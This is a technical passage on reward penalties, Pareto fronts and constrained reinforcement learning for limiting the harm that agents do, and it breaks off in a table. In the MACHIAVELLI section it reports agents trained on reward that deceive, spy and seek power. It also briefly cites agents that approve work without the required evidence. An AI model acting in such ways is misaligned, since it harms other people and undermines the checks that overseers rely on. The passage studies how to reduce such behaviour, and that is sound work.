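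Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give exact definitions. The agent has its own reward $R_0$ and an ethical reward with two parts. The normative part, $R_N$, is −1 each time the agent does something that a norm prohibits or omits something that a norm requires. The evaluative part, $R_E$, pays up to 1 for a praiseworthy act. A policy is ethical if it never incurs a normative penalty and collects as much evaluative reward as any policy can. It is ethical-optimal if it also earns the most of its own reward among the ethical policies. The agent trains on

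$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

If we drop $R_E$ and take harm to be what the norms prohibit, this is the earlier penalty with $w$ in place of λ.

Their theorem covers any finite MDP in which at least one ethical policy exists. For every such problem there is a weight $w$ that makes all optimal policies ethical-optimal. The reason takes only a few lines. Write $V_0$ for a policy's own return and $V_e$ for its ethical return, with stars for an ethical-optimal policy. An unethical policy has a lower ethical return, so it can match the ethical-optimal one only if

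$$w \le \frac{V_0 - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e}$$

The right-hand side is the extra reward that the policy earns per unit of ethical shortfall. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies (those that always choose the same action in the same state), so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it is enough. Policies that randomise cannot score higher than the best deterministic one. If we treat C as the ethical route, the ratio is 5/6 for A and 2/3 for B, so the threshold is again 5/6.

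To find the weight, the algorithm first computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive weighting. It then takes the two points on the hull with the highest ethical returns, solves for the weight at which they tie, and adds a small margin. The point with the second-highest ethical return must come from the hull, not from the whole Pareto front. Among the three routes, the second-highest on the front is B, which would give a threshold of 2/3. An agent with λ = 0.7 would then choose A, which scores 5.8 against 5 for C.

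Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small gridworld, the Public Civility Game. Two agents travel from home to work, and garbage blocks the path of the one on the left. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. It earns 20 for reaching its goal and loses 1 on every other step. Hitting the other agent has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin has one of +1. The other agent follows a fixed script with some randomness at the start. The hull contains three policies:

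| Policy | Own return | Ethical return | Optimal when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

With a weight just above the threshold, the agent learned to use the bin, and its returns settled in fewer than 1,500 episodes. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The researchers expected this result because the theorem and the convergence proof for Q-learning together imply it, so the test is more a check on the implementation than new evidence. The steep fall in the agent's own return, from 4.67 to 0.59, reflects the discount factor of 0.7, which takes 30% off the value of arriving for each step of delay.

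The theorem's guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, an ethical policy must exist. There is none if every available route breaks a norm, or if the agent can earn the most praise only by breaking one. A high weight on harm alone would still lead the agent to the least harmful route, but that route could do a lot of harm. Second, the norms must cover the harm in question. Third, the agent must find an optimal policy. Q-learning does so in a small problem, given enough exploration, but large neural networks aren't guaranteed to.

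*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to several moral values ranked by importance. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that values safety, comfort and achievement (its own objective), and behaves differently depending on their order.

### Several agents that learn at once

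When several agents learn together, the best policy for each can depend on what the others do. The 2023 paper therefore looks for dominant policies, which are best for an agent whatever the others do. The theorem then needs the stronger assumption that each agent has a policy that, whatever the others do, does best on the ethical reward and earns the most of the agent's own reward among ethical policies. If every agent has such a policy, some weight makes all of these policies dominant under the combined reward.

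Many ordinary situations do not meet this condition. When two vans meet in a narrow lane, pulling to the left avoids a collision only if the other van also pulls to its own left, so neither has a policy that is best whatever the other does. *Building Multi-Agent Environments with Theoretical Guarantees on the Learning of Ethical Policies* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez), an earlier workshop version, leaves to future work a test for whether a given problem meets the condition, and notes that the corresponding question for Markov games in general is open.

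The researchers compute the weight by holding all agents but one to their ethical policies and running the single-agent algorithm for the remaining one. They repeat this for each agent and keep the largest weight. This method is correct only if an agent needs the largest weight when the others already behave ethically. The researchers have in mind cases where a few agents are enough, such as rescuing a child from a shallow pond, which takes only one rescuer.

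The workshop paper applied the procedure to the civility game with two learners and ethical rewards of 10 instead of 1. The agent nearer its goal needed a weight of 0.7, and the other needed 0.49. Both learned to use the bin, which reduced their own undiscounted reward by about 6%.

The more ambitious 2023 test uses the Ethical Gathering Game, in which two agents collect apples from three cells on a small grid. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and can donate apples to a shared box or take apples from it. When both step onto the same cell, the more efficient one gets the apple. An agent loses 1 point on every step when it has too few apples to survive, gains 1 for each apple it gathers and loses 1 for each apple it gives away. The ethical reward is −1 for taking from the box when the agent already has enough, and +0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room. If both agents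 have a surplus, donating is worth 0.7*w* − 1 to each of them and taking is worth −*w*, whatever the other does, so the assumptions hold here.

With room for five apples in the box, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needed 1.6, so the researchers used 2.6 for both. They trained the agents for 60,000 episodes and then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps each. Both agents survived in 40% of the runs when they had trained only on their own rewards, and in all of the runs when they had trained on the combined reward. The result was the same with a smaller and a larger box. With the combined reward, the more efficient agent ended with 21.4 apples on average instead of 34.5, and the less efficient one with 15.1 instead of 8.5.

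This changes who survives, and neither agent had to value the other's survival. But the reward was for exactly the act that keeps the weaker agent alive. The researchers took that reward as given and describe it as illustrative, so the experiment doesn't test whether a designer would know which acts to reward.

The exact computation also works only on small problems. In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues replace it with an approximate procedure that uses deep reinforcement learning.

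### A delivery agent on a bridge

In a separate test for a master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a gridworld in which an agent carries a package across a narrow bridge over a river. The agent can push people off the bridge by colliding with them, and people sometimes fall in by themselves and drown unless the agent pulls them out. Dargasz used the single-agent algorithm to weigh pushes and rescues against deliveries.

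The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every episode began in the same place, and 3.56 when Dargasz required ethical behaviour from every possible state. The difference came from a state in which the agent is about to deliver the package and has to turn back to rescue someone. A weight that is high enough for the usual starting point can therefore be far too low for situations the agent seldom meets.

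An agent trained with a weight of 3.45, close to the higher figure, delivered every package and pushed nobody in 1,000 test episodes. It rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which someone needed rescuing, and it learned to wait where a person was going to fall in.

The threshold for the weight also changed with the map. When Dargasz made people fall in from a bridge instead of the shore, it rose from 1.95 to 2.2. In another pair of maps, a person who blocked one bridge moved to the other, and the threshold rose from 1.95 to 2.49. In the first pair, the agent trained on the old map made a rescue in only 61 of the 791 episodes that required one, while an agent trained on the new map with the new weight made one in all 817. The old policy therefore did not transfer, but this is not direct evidence about the old weight, because Dargasz did not train a new agent on the new map with that weight.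 By the theorem, though, a weight below the new threshold no longer guarantees ethical behaviour from every state.

Dargasz also questions whether the guarantee is always what people want. On one map, the agent could go straight to a person in the water or take a slightly longer route and deliver the package on the way. It went straight there. Discounting makes a later rescue count for less, and when the weight is above the threshold, the agent's own reward affects only the choice between policies that are equally good ethically. Many people would think the detour acceptable, since the person was in no danger of drowning.

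### Rare harm

The theorem gives a weight for each finite problem, but no single weight works for all of them. Suppose the delivery agent can cut across a pavement. This gains it $g$ points and does one unit of harm with probability $q$. On average the shortcut is worth $g - \lambda q$, so the penalty deters the agent only if

$$\lambda > \frac{g}{q}$$

If cutting across the pavement gains 1 point and causes harm once in a hundred tries, λ has to be above 100 to deter it. If harm comes once in a thousand tries, λ has to be above 1,000. But any λ above 5/6 keeps the agent off route A, so an agent with λ = 1 would take the quiet route C and still cut across the pavement every time, for an average penalty of 0.01.

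So a designer who wants to stop the shortcut has to know how often it does harm. Suppose the designer thinks it does harm once in fifty tries, which puts the threshold at 50, and sets λ to 60 to be safe. If the true rate is once in a hundred, the average penalty is 0.6 against a gain of 1, and the optimal policy takes the shortcut at every opportunity. A harm signal that misses half of the injuries has the same effect, because it doubles the threshold from 100 to 200.

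If somebody can defend a weight of 60 points per unit of harm, an economist might argue that the agent is right to take the shortcut, because a 1% chance of one unit of harm carries an expected penalty of 0.6, which is less than the gain of 1. The designer then needs to know only how many points a unit of harm should count for, and the agent can learn from experience how often harm occurs. A serious injury should also count as much more than one unit, and if it counts as 1,000, any weight above 0.1 is enough to stop the shortcut. But if engineers tune the weight by trial and error, the value they settle on depends on how often harm occurs, even if nobody has measured that frequency.

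Setting λ very high to be safe can cause other problems. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar look for the smallest sufficient weight because an excessive one could make the agents disregard their own objectives and put their learning at risk. The same λ also multiplies every other harm. With λ = 110, if route C did just 0.05 units of harm, it would score −0.5, and an agent that could earn 0 by staying at the depot would stop delivering. If the agent must never take the shortcut, prohibiting it directly avoids this problem.

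Rare harm is also slow to learn from. With λ = 110, the shortcut's average reward is −0.1, but each try yields either +1 or −109, with a standard deviation of about 11. The agent would need roughly 12,000 tries to reduce the standard error of its estimate to 0.1, and on a real street those tries would cause about 120 units of harm. Every try before the first injury yields +1, and there is a 37% chance that the first hundred tries cause no injury.

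The frequency can also change as agents improve. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive a similar dependence for language-model agents that check each other's work. As the work becomes more reliable, the penalty needed to stop an agent from approving it without the required evidence rises without limit.

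## Computing the whole Pareto front and choosing a point on it

A designer who fixes λ decides how much weight to give harm against reward before seeing what the agent can do. The alternative is to compute many trade-offs first and let somebody choose among them. For the delivery agent, the result would be a short list of routes with the reward and recorded harm of each. Methods differ in which policies they can find and how much training they need.

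### A sweep of weights and a coin

The simplest method is to train a separate agent on $r - \lambda h$ for each of many values of the penalty weight λ, record each agent's return and harm, and drop any outcome that another one dominates. With λ = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 2, the delivery agent learns route A in eight runs and route C in twelve. The twenty runs therefore yield two policies, and none finds route B because no value of λ makes it optimal.

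Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) point out in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* that it is not obvious which weights will cover the front well. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of objectives. If two groups of residents each had their own harm signal, trying twenty values for each weight would take 400 runs.

A method called optimistic linear support chooses the weights better, by using the results of earlier runs. It first finds the policies at the two extremes, here A and C, and calculates the weight at which they tie, 5/6. It then trains at that weight. If some policy scored more than 5 there, it would be a new corner of the front, and the search would continue on either side of it. No policy does, so the search stops after three runs. If each run finds an optimal policy, the method finds every corner of the front, but only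 the corners, and *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) notes that building the rest of the front from them is not trivial. Straight lines between neighbouring corners are enough for two objectives, but with more objectives it is harder to tell which corners to connect.

The points on those lines are randomised policies. If the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start of each day and takes A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, then on average

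$$\text{reward} = 5 + 5p \qquad\qquad \text{harm} = 6p$$

With a fair coin, the agent earns 7.5 for 3 units of harm, which dominates B's 7 for 3. With $p = 0.4$, it earns 7, the same as on B, but causes only 2.4 units of harm. Researchers call this a mixture policy. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, use the term convex coverage set for a set of policies that includes a best one for every weighted sum. They note that where mixtures are acceptable, such a set can be enough to construct the whole Pareto front, which saves a great deal of computation.

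Mixtures are not always acceptable, because a good average does not help people harmed on bad days. Deschamps and colleagues imagine a delivery company with two large clients. If the company flips a coin each day to decide which client gets the truck, it treats both equally over many days, but each day one client gets nothing and may end its contract. For residents who can't tolerate 6 units of harm on any day, B is still the best of the three routes, so a designer needs a method that can find it.

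### Pareto Q-learning

Van Moffaert and Nowé's method, Pareto Q-learning, looks for all the undominated policies in a single run. Ordinary Q-learning stores one number for each state and action, $Q(s,a)$, and after every step moves it towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $s'$ is the next state. With vectors there may be no maximum, since none of (10, −6), (7, −3) and (5, 0) is the largest. Pareto Q-learning therefore stores a set of vectors. Let $ND$ be the operation that deletes every dominated vector from a set. Each time the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the algorithm makes two updates:

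$$ND_t(s,a) \leftarrow ND\Big(\bigcup_{a'} Q_{\text{set}}(s',a')\Big)$$

$$\bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \leftarrow \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) + \frac{\mathbf{r} - \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a)}{n(s,a)}$$

The first collects the best trade-offs available from the next state. The second keeps a running average of the immediate reward vector, with $n(s,a)$ counting the visits. When the agent needs the value of an action, the algorithm puts the two together:

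$$Q_{\text{set}}(s,a) = \bar{\mathbf{R}}(s,a) \oplus \gamma\, ND_t(s,a)$$

Here ⊕ adds the average reward vector to every vector in the set. If the algorithm stored only the sums, it would have to match each old vector with the new one that updates it, which is hard because vectors keep entering and leaving the sets as estimates improve. Storing the average reward vector and the set separately avoids this.

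Suppose the delivery van has to load before it picks a route, loading reduces the reward by 1 point and harms nobody, and γ = 1. The set for loading is then (9, −6), (6, −3) and (4, 0). If somebody chooses (6, −3), the agent loads the van and subtracts the (−1, 0) it received from (6, −3), which leaves (7, −3). It then takes route B, the action whose set contains (7, −3).

The agent has to track its target this way because choices that are each undominated can add up to a dominated total. With two deliveries a day, taking B twice earns 14 and causes 6 units of harm, while taking A and then C earns 15 and causes the same harm. An agent that picked any undominated route for each delivery could take B twice.

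The method can find B in the single-delivery case because it never forms a weighted sum. Van Moffaert and Nowé state that it learns the entire front of deterministic policies, including those that depend on the time step, if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. They base their argument for convergence on an older dynamic programming method by White but give no formal proof.

The sets can become very large, which restricts the exact approach to small problems. Two deliveries a day give five undominated totals. If each delivery had twice the reward and twice the harm of the one before, ten deliveries would give at least 1,024, since every combination of A and C would be on the front. The sets can grow even faster when an action can lead to several states, because the algorithm has to combine each vector from one state with each vector from the others. Ten trade-offs in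 each of three possible next states produce 1,000 combinations before any pruning.

### One network for every weight

For larger problems, researchers usually train a single neural network that takes the objective weights as an input alongside the state. They sample the weights at random during training, and the network learns which actions are best for each set of weights. A user can then change the agent's behaviour by adjusting the weights, without retraining the network.

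One network can replace hundreds of separate runs, but it has to generalise to weights that rarely came up in training, so its policy at a given setting is not guaranteed to be on the Pareto front. Most of these networks also use weighted sums. Deschamps and colleagues observe that some papers on them claim Pareto coverage, although weighted sums can reach only the convex part of the front.

Weighted sums cause a further problem for a dial. At λ = 5/6 the delivery agent's best outcome jumps from A to C, and at the jump itself there is no unique best outcome for the network to learn. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid this with a different rule. It starts from an ideal point **I** that no policy can beat on any objective, here a reward of 10 with no harm, and looks at how far an outcome **f** falls short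 of it on each objective $k$, with positive weights $\omega_k$ that add up to 1:

$$u(\mathbf{f}, \omega) = -\tau \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{\omega_k (I_k - f_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

When the smoothing parameter τ is small, $u$ is close to minus the largest weighted shortfall, so the rule favours outcomes without a large shortfall on any objective. With both weights at ½, A falls short by 0 on reward and 3 on harm, B by 1.5 on each, and C by 2.5 on reward and 0 on harm. The rule therefore chooses B, which has the smallest maximum shortfall of the three. If the agent may randomise, it can do better by taking A on five days in eleven and C on the rest, which reduces the largest shortfall to about 1.36.

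Kubo and colleagues prove that in any finite problem with randomised policies, each choice of positive weights has exactly one best outcome, that this outcome is on the Pareto front, and that every point on the front is best for some weights. As long as no weight gets close to zero, a small change in the weights changes the outcome only slightly. The gap between their exact algorithm's score and the best score shrinks at a rate of $1/k$ after $k$ rounds. These proofs don't cover the neural-network version. On eight standard test tasks, that version had the best average rank among recent methods on hypervolume, the usual score for a front.

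Training a handful of policies and using whichever suits the weights is a compromise between one network and hundreds of runs. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, assign each recorded episode to the policy that scores highest under that episode's weights, and update only that policy. In their theory, under strong assumptions about exploration, the total loss over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy for each weight grows roughly as $\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)\,T}$. Here Γ is a conflict coefficient, which is 0 when the underlying policies visit the same situations and take the same actions equally often.

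The number of policies needed depends on the shape of the front. If one policy is best on every objective, that policy is enough. A straight front needs two policies and their mixtures, and a curved one needs more. In a small problem with a curved front, the error from approximating the optimal policies with mixtures fell from 0.186 with 3 policies to 0.0001 with 21. On a simulated hopping robot, it fell only from 0.443 with 3 policies to 0.231 with 15, so a handful of policies approximates the optimal ones only roughly there.

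### Scoring a front

Hypervolume measures how much of the space of outcomes a set of policies dominates. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than anything the agent would do, draws a rectangle from it to each outcome, and takes the area that the rectangles cover together. (With three objectives it is a volume.) For the delivery agent, take a reward of 0 and a harm of 10 as the reference point. A then covers a strip 4 units wide, from harm 10 down to harm 6, at a height of 10. B adds 3 more units of width at a height of 7, and C another 3 at a height of 5:

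$$4 \times 10 + 3 \times 7 + 3 \times 5 = 76$$

Without B the area is 4 × 10 + 6 × 5 = 70. If the agent may also mix A and C, the front between them becomes a straight line and the area rises to 85.

Van Moffaert and Nowé use hypervolume both to compare algorithms and to guide exploration, because it is the only measure known to rise whenever a set improves in the sense of Pareto dominance. But a set with a higher hypervolume is not always better in that sense. Suppose one algorithm finds A, B and C, and another misses B but finds a route that earns 17 for 9 units of harm. The second set scores 77 and the first 76, though residents would surely prefer the first. The reference point also matters. If it had a harm of 6, route A would add no area, and an algorithm could drop it without lowering its score.

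Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 8% in hypervolume, and Kubo and colleagues report a better rank. Their fronts are better overall by this measure, but the improvement may lie in a region of high harm where nobody would want to choose a point.

### Is one number enough?

Computing a Pareto front and choosing a point on it would be unnecessary if a single reward could achieve the same result. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argue that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that even if this is true of reward in general, it is not true of a single-number reward. They add that an agent built on a single number carries too great a risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

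Silver and colleagues' first premise is that one number can represent a wide variety of goals, including weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. For example, a reward that subtracts 100 points whenever the day's harm exceeds 3 selects route B, which no weighted sum can select. But no reward can make the coin toss between A and C the uniquely best policy, because the toss scores the average of what A and C score and so never beats the better of the two. A designer who wants the most reward for an average harm of at most 3 therefore can't express that goal as a reward for a single day.

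A single reward can still work if each episode lasts a year instead of a day. The reward can then include a penalty on the year's total harm, and the agent can meet the target by alternating between A and C. But the agent has to remember the year's harm so far, and the penalty arrives only at the end. More generally, Hayes and colleagues note that non-linear preferences break the additivity of rewards that many learning methods depend on.

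The second premise is that general solutions are better than special ones. Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as answers to special cases. It seems more natural to call the single reward the special case, since it is a vector with one component. More general methods do take more computation, as the growth of the sets in Pareto Q-learning shows, and that is a fair argument for using one number when one is enough.

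A single reward also fixes the trade-off before training starts, and Hayes and colleagues point out that people change their minds. An agent with one fixed reward then needs retraining, while a user with a menu of policies can switch to another. For harm to other parties, this timing problem seems to me the strongest part of the case against a single number, because it is easy to write a reward that produces route B once somebody has chosen it.

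### The MACHIAVELLI games

The best-known attempt to chart reward against harm on a larger scale is MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023. It consists of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list. It earns points for reaching goals in the story.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of label that record the harm each action does. Ethical violations include killing, stealing, deception and spying. Disutility covers scenes in which the agent's action lowers other characters' wellbeing. Power-seeking covers gains in money, physical force, social influence and influence over others' wellbeing. The totals for violations and disutility count scenes regardless of severity, so a murder adds as much as a petty theft.

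Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a language model that scores each action for harm. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent's estimate of the action's value drops by a fixed amount:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\text{harm}}(s,a) > c\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the predicted harm exceeds the threshold $c$ and 0 otherwise. This is again a penalty weight, applied to predicted harm. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) summarises the original results. Agents trained without such a restraint were the best at reaching their goals and behaved unethically most often. Language models such as GPT-4 also faced a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically.

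Mujtaba and colleagues retrained the agents on ten of the games and added their own method. It leaves the reward-trained agent unchanged but, during play, blends its action probabilities with those of classifiers that recognise harmful actions. The setting α is the classifiers' share of the blend. They report points as a percentage of those available, and each kind of harm on a scale where a random player scores 100.

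| Agent | Points | Violations | Disutility | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 162 | 177 | 164 |
| With artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Blended, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 102 | 96 |
| Blended, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 96 | 88 |

The conscience removed most of the excess harm and lowered the score by 2 points. Moving from the conscience to the half-and-half blend reduced violations by only about 6 more and lowered the score by another 12 points. Mujtaba and colleagues correctly conclude that blending beats the conscience on ethical behaviour, but at α = 1 the agent earns no more than a random player. I would choose the conscience unless the remaining violations were very serious. The comparison is also not quite like for like, because each blended agent steered against only one kind of harm and the table averages their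 results.

The totals also don't show shifts between kinds of harm. Across the steered agents, less killing and physical harm tended to go with more deception and spying, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. When Mujtaba and colleagues used the classifiers to steer agents with a conscience in the opposite direction, deception and killing rose nearly to the level of agents trained on reward alone.

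Later work has raised doubts about the labels. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested an automatic detector of bad behaviour on 44 benchmarks, four of them drawn from MACHIAVELLI. In all four, the labels depend on annotated consequences that aren't evident from the scene or the options shown. A conscience given only this text therefore can't always predict the harm that the benchmark will record. Researchers still use the benchmark, but the results so far are a poor guide to current language models, because the 2025 re-run used versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The result for the conscience is more useful, as an example of a large cut in recorded harm with very little loss of reward.

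### Who chooses the point

Somebody still has to choose a point on the front, and the delivery firm would pick A while the residents would pick C. Computing the front gives them more information when they argue about the choice.

Hayes and colleagues describe a reservoir whose operators must store water for farmers downstream without flooding people on the shore. Doubling the weight on irrigation does not necessarily double the water farmers get, so a government that negotiates over weights has to guess at the outcomes. If it can see the policies and their outcomes, it can negotiate over the amounts of water and flooding directly. Switching policies later can still be expensive. In military purchasing, another of their examples, a country may have to pay to wind down one production line and set up another.

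People may also find it easier to compare outcomes than to state weights. To learn a reward from people, researchers usually show them two episodes at a time and ask which is better. They commonly discard the answer when a person can't say. For the delivery agent, this could mean discarding every answer, because no route dominates another and a careful judge might decline to rank any pair.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat "incomparable" as an answer in its own right, next to "the first is better", "the second is better" and "they are equal". In their model each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the differences between the two episodes on two objectives, the scores are

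$$\text{first: } \tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{second: } -\tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{equal: } a \qquad \text{incomparable: } c\,\tfrac{|\delta_1-\delta_2|}{\sqrt{2}} + b$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ describe the judge. Take $a = 0.5$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$. Between A and B the differences are 3 and −3, and the judge answers "incomparable" about 95% of the time. Between B and a route that earns 6 for 4 units of harm, both differences are 1. The likeliest answer is then that B is better, at 47%, and "incomparable" falls to 17%.

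A learner can try to recover both objectives from many such answers, but Drago and colleagues prove that this is harder than learning a single reward. "Incomparable" is the same answer whichever episode comes first, so it shows that the objectives conflict but not which episode is better on which objective. As a result, with two or more objectives, fitting any model that behaves sensibly in clear-cut cases is a non-convex problem, so a local optimum is not guaranteed to be the best overall. Their error bound for the learned model includes a term that more data does not remove. They also assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are, so the method can't discover a group of victims that the designer overlooked.

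All of this assumes that the parties agree on what each policy will do. If they do, then by a theorem of Harsanyi's, an agent acting for several people with different aims can reach a Pareto optimal policy by maximising a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* extends the theorem to people with different beliefs about the environment. Each person's weight then has to rise or fall according to how well their beliefs predict what the agent observes.

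Suppose the firm thinks each morning has a 90% chance of being dry, the residents think 10%, and the weather affects neither reward nor harm. The firm cares only about reward, the residents only about harm, and both start with equal weight. If the first morning is dry, the firm's weight becomes nine times the residents', and the agent takes A. If it is wet, the ratio is reversed, and the agent takes C. The firm therefore expects a reward of 9.5 that morning, and the residents expect 0.6 units of harm. Both prefer this to a coin toss between A and C, which has an expected reward of 7.5 and an expected harm of 3.

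The firm and the residents can't both be right about the weather. If nine mornings in ten are dry, the residents can expect 5.4 units of harm on that first morning. After three dry mornings in a row, the firm's weight is 729 times theirs, and from then on the agent will take A almost regardless of the weather. The policy is Pareto optimal by the beliefs each side held at the start, but it makes the residents' protection depend on how accurately they forecast rain.

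## Keeping expected harm within a budget

Residents may find it easier to say how much harm they will put up with than what a unit of it should cost. A designer can then set a harm budget, $b$, and train the agent to earn as much as it can within it:

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(\pi) \le b$$

A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has the states, actions and transitions of an ordinary MDP, plus one or more harm signals, each with its own budget. $H(\pi)$ is an expectation, so the budget limits average harm over many episodes, and a single day can exceed it. (Limits on each episode need other methods.)

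If the residents accept an average of 3 units of harm a day, the best policy is to choose between A and C by tossing a fair coin. This earns 7.5 on average, while route B earns 7 for the same average harm. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise, but the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to, as Bai, Bedi and colleagues point out in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021).

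When researchers say that a method guarantees a harm budget, they may mean that the optimal policy stays within the budget, that harm averages out to the budget over a long run, that every policy during training stays within it, or that the policy still stays within it after the environment changes. A method can provide one of these guarantees without the others.

### The price that goes with a budget

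The usual way to solve a CMDP is to turn the budget back into a penalty. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(H(\pi) - b\big)$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is constant, so the policy that maximises $L$ also maximises $R - \lambda H$. The penalty weight $\lambda$, here called a Lagrange multiplier, works as before, except that the budget now determines its value.

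Let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy reaches at a given $\lambda \ge 0$. A policy within the budget has $H \le b$, so its $L$ is at least its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper limit on the best reward within the budget. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this limit as low as possible. This problem is convex and has one variable per budget, so it is easy to solve if $D$ is easy to calculate. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest $D$ and the best reward within the budget.

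For the delivery agent, routes A, B and C give

$$D(\lambda) = \max\,(10 - 3\lambda,\; 7,\; 5 + 3\lambda)$$

As λ increases, the line for A falls and the line for C rises. They cross at λ = 5/6, where $D$ is 7.5. The coin toss also earns 7.5, so there is no gap. If the agent had to commit to one route, the most it could earn within the budget would be 7, from B, and the gap would be 0.5.

The multiplier is also useful in a negotiation. For any budget $b$ between 0 and 6, the firm's best average reward is $5 + \tfrac{5}{6}b$, so each unit the residents take off the budget lowers that reward by 5/6 of a point.

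Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero in every CMDP where rewards and harm signals are bounded and at least one policy does strictly less harm than the budget allows. The second requirement is called Slater's condition. Route C satisfies it with a budget of 3, but no route does with a budget of 0, so the theorem no longer applies, although the gap happens to stay at zero in this small example. A budget that no route can meet causes a worse problem. If C did 1 unit of harm and the budget were 0.5, no multiplier would be high enough, and an algorithm that raised λ whenever harm exceeded the budget would keep raising it forever.

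### Why there is no gap

The theorem is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy, since averaging two policies does not average their returns. For example, one policy for a van turns left at a fork and drives on to the customer, but would stop if the van were on the right-hand road. Another turns right and drives on to the same customer, but would stop on the left-hand road. If we average their action probabilities in every state, the van picks a road at random and then stops on it half the time, even though both original policies always reach the customer.

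Paternain and colleagues avoid this by describing a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

$$\rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

Return and harm are both linear in ρ, since

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

and $H(\pi)$ has the same form with $h$ in place of $r$. For any two policies, moreover, there is a third whose occupancy measure is the average of theirs. At the fork, this third policy takes each road half the time and always drives on, because only the policy that uses a road contributes to what the van does there. The best reward therefore forms a concave curve as the budget grows, without dents like the one at route B, and a standard result in convex analysis then gives a gap of zero.

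When the states and actions are finite, the problem becomes a linear programme over ρ. Bai and colleagues write out this programme and recover the policy by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$. A standard solver can find the optimal policy this way, but it needs the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not have.

Neural networks can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε in every state, the resulting loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, with a constant that grows with λ. They also warn that many networks in use output only the mean, and perhaps the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network cannot represent an even split between two very different actions with nothing in between, which is the kind of policy that is optimal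 for the delivery agent.

### Raising and lowering λ

Nobody has to know in advance that the multiplier is 5/6. A primal-dual algorithm finds it by alternating between two updates. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then adjusts λ according to the harm it measures:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(H(\pi_k) - b)\big)$$

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. λ goes up when harm is over the budget and down when it is under. With η = 0.1 and one update a day, the delivery agent behaves as follows.

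| Day | λ | Best route | Harm | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 6 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | 6 | +0.3 |
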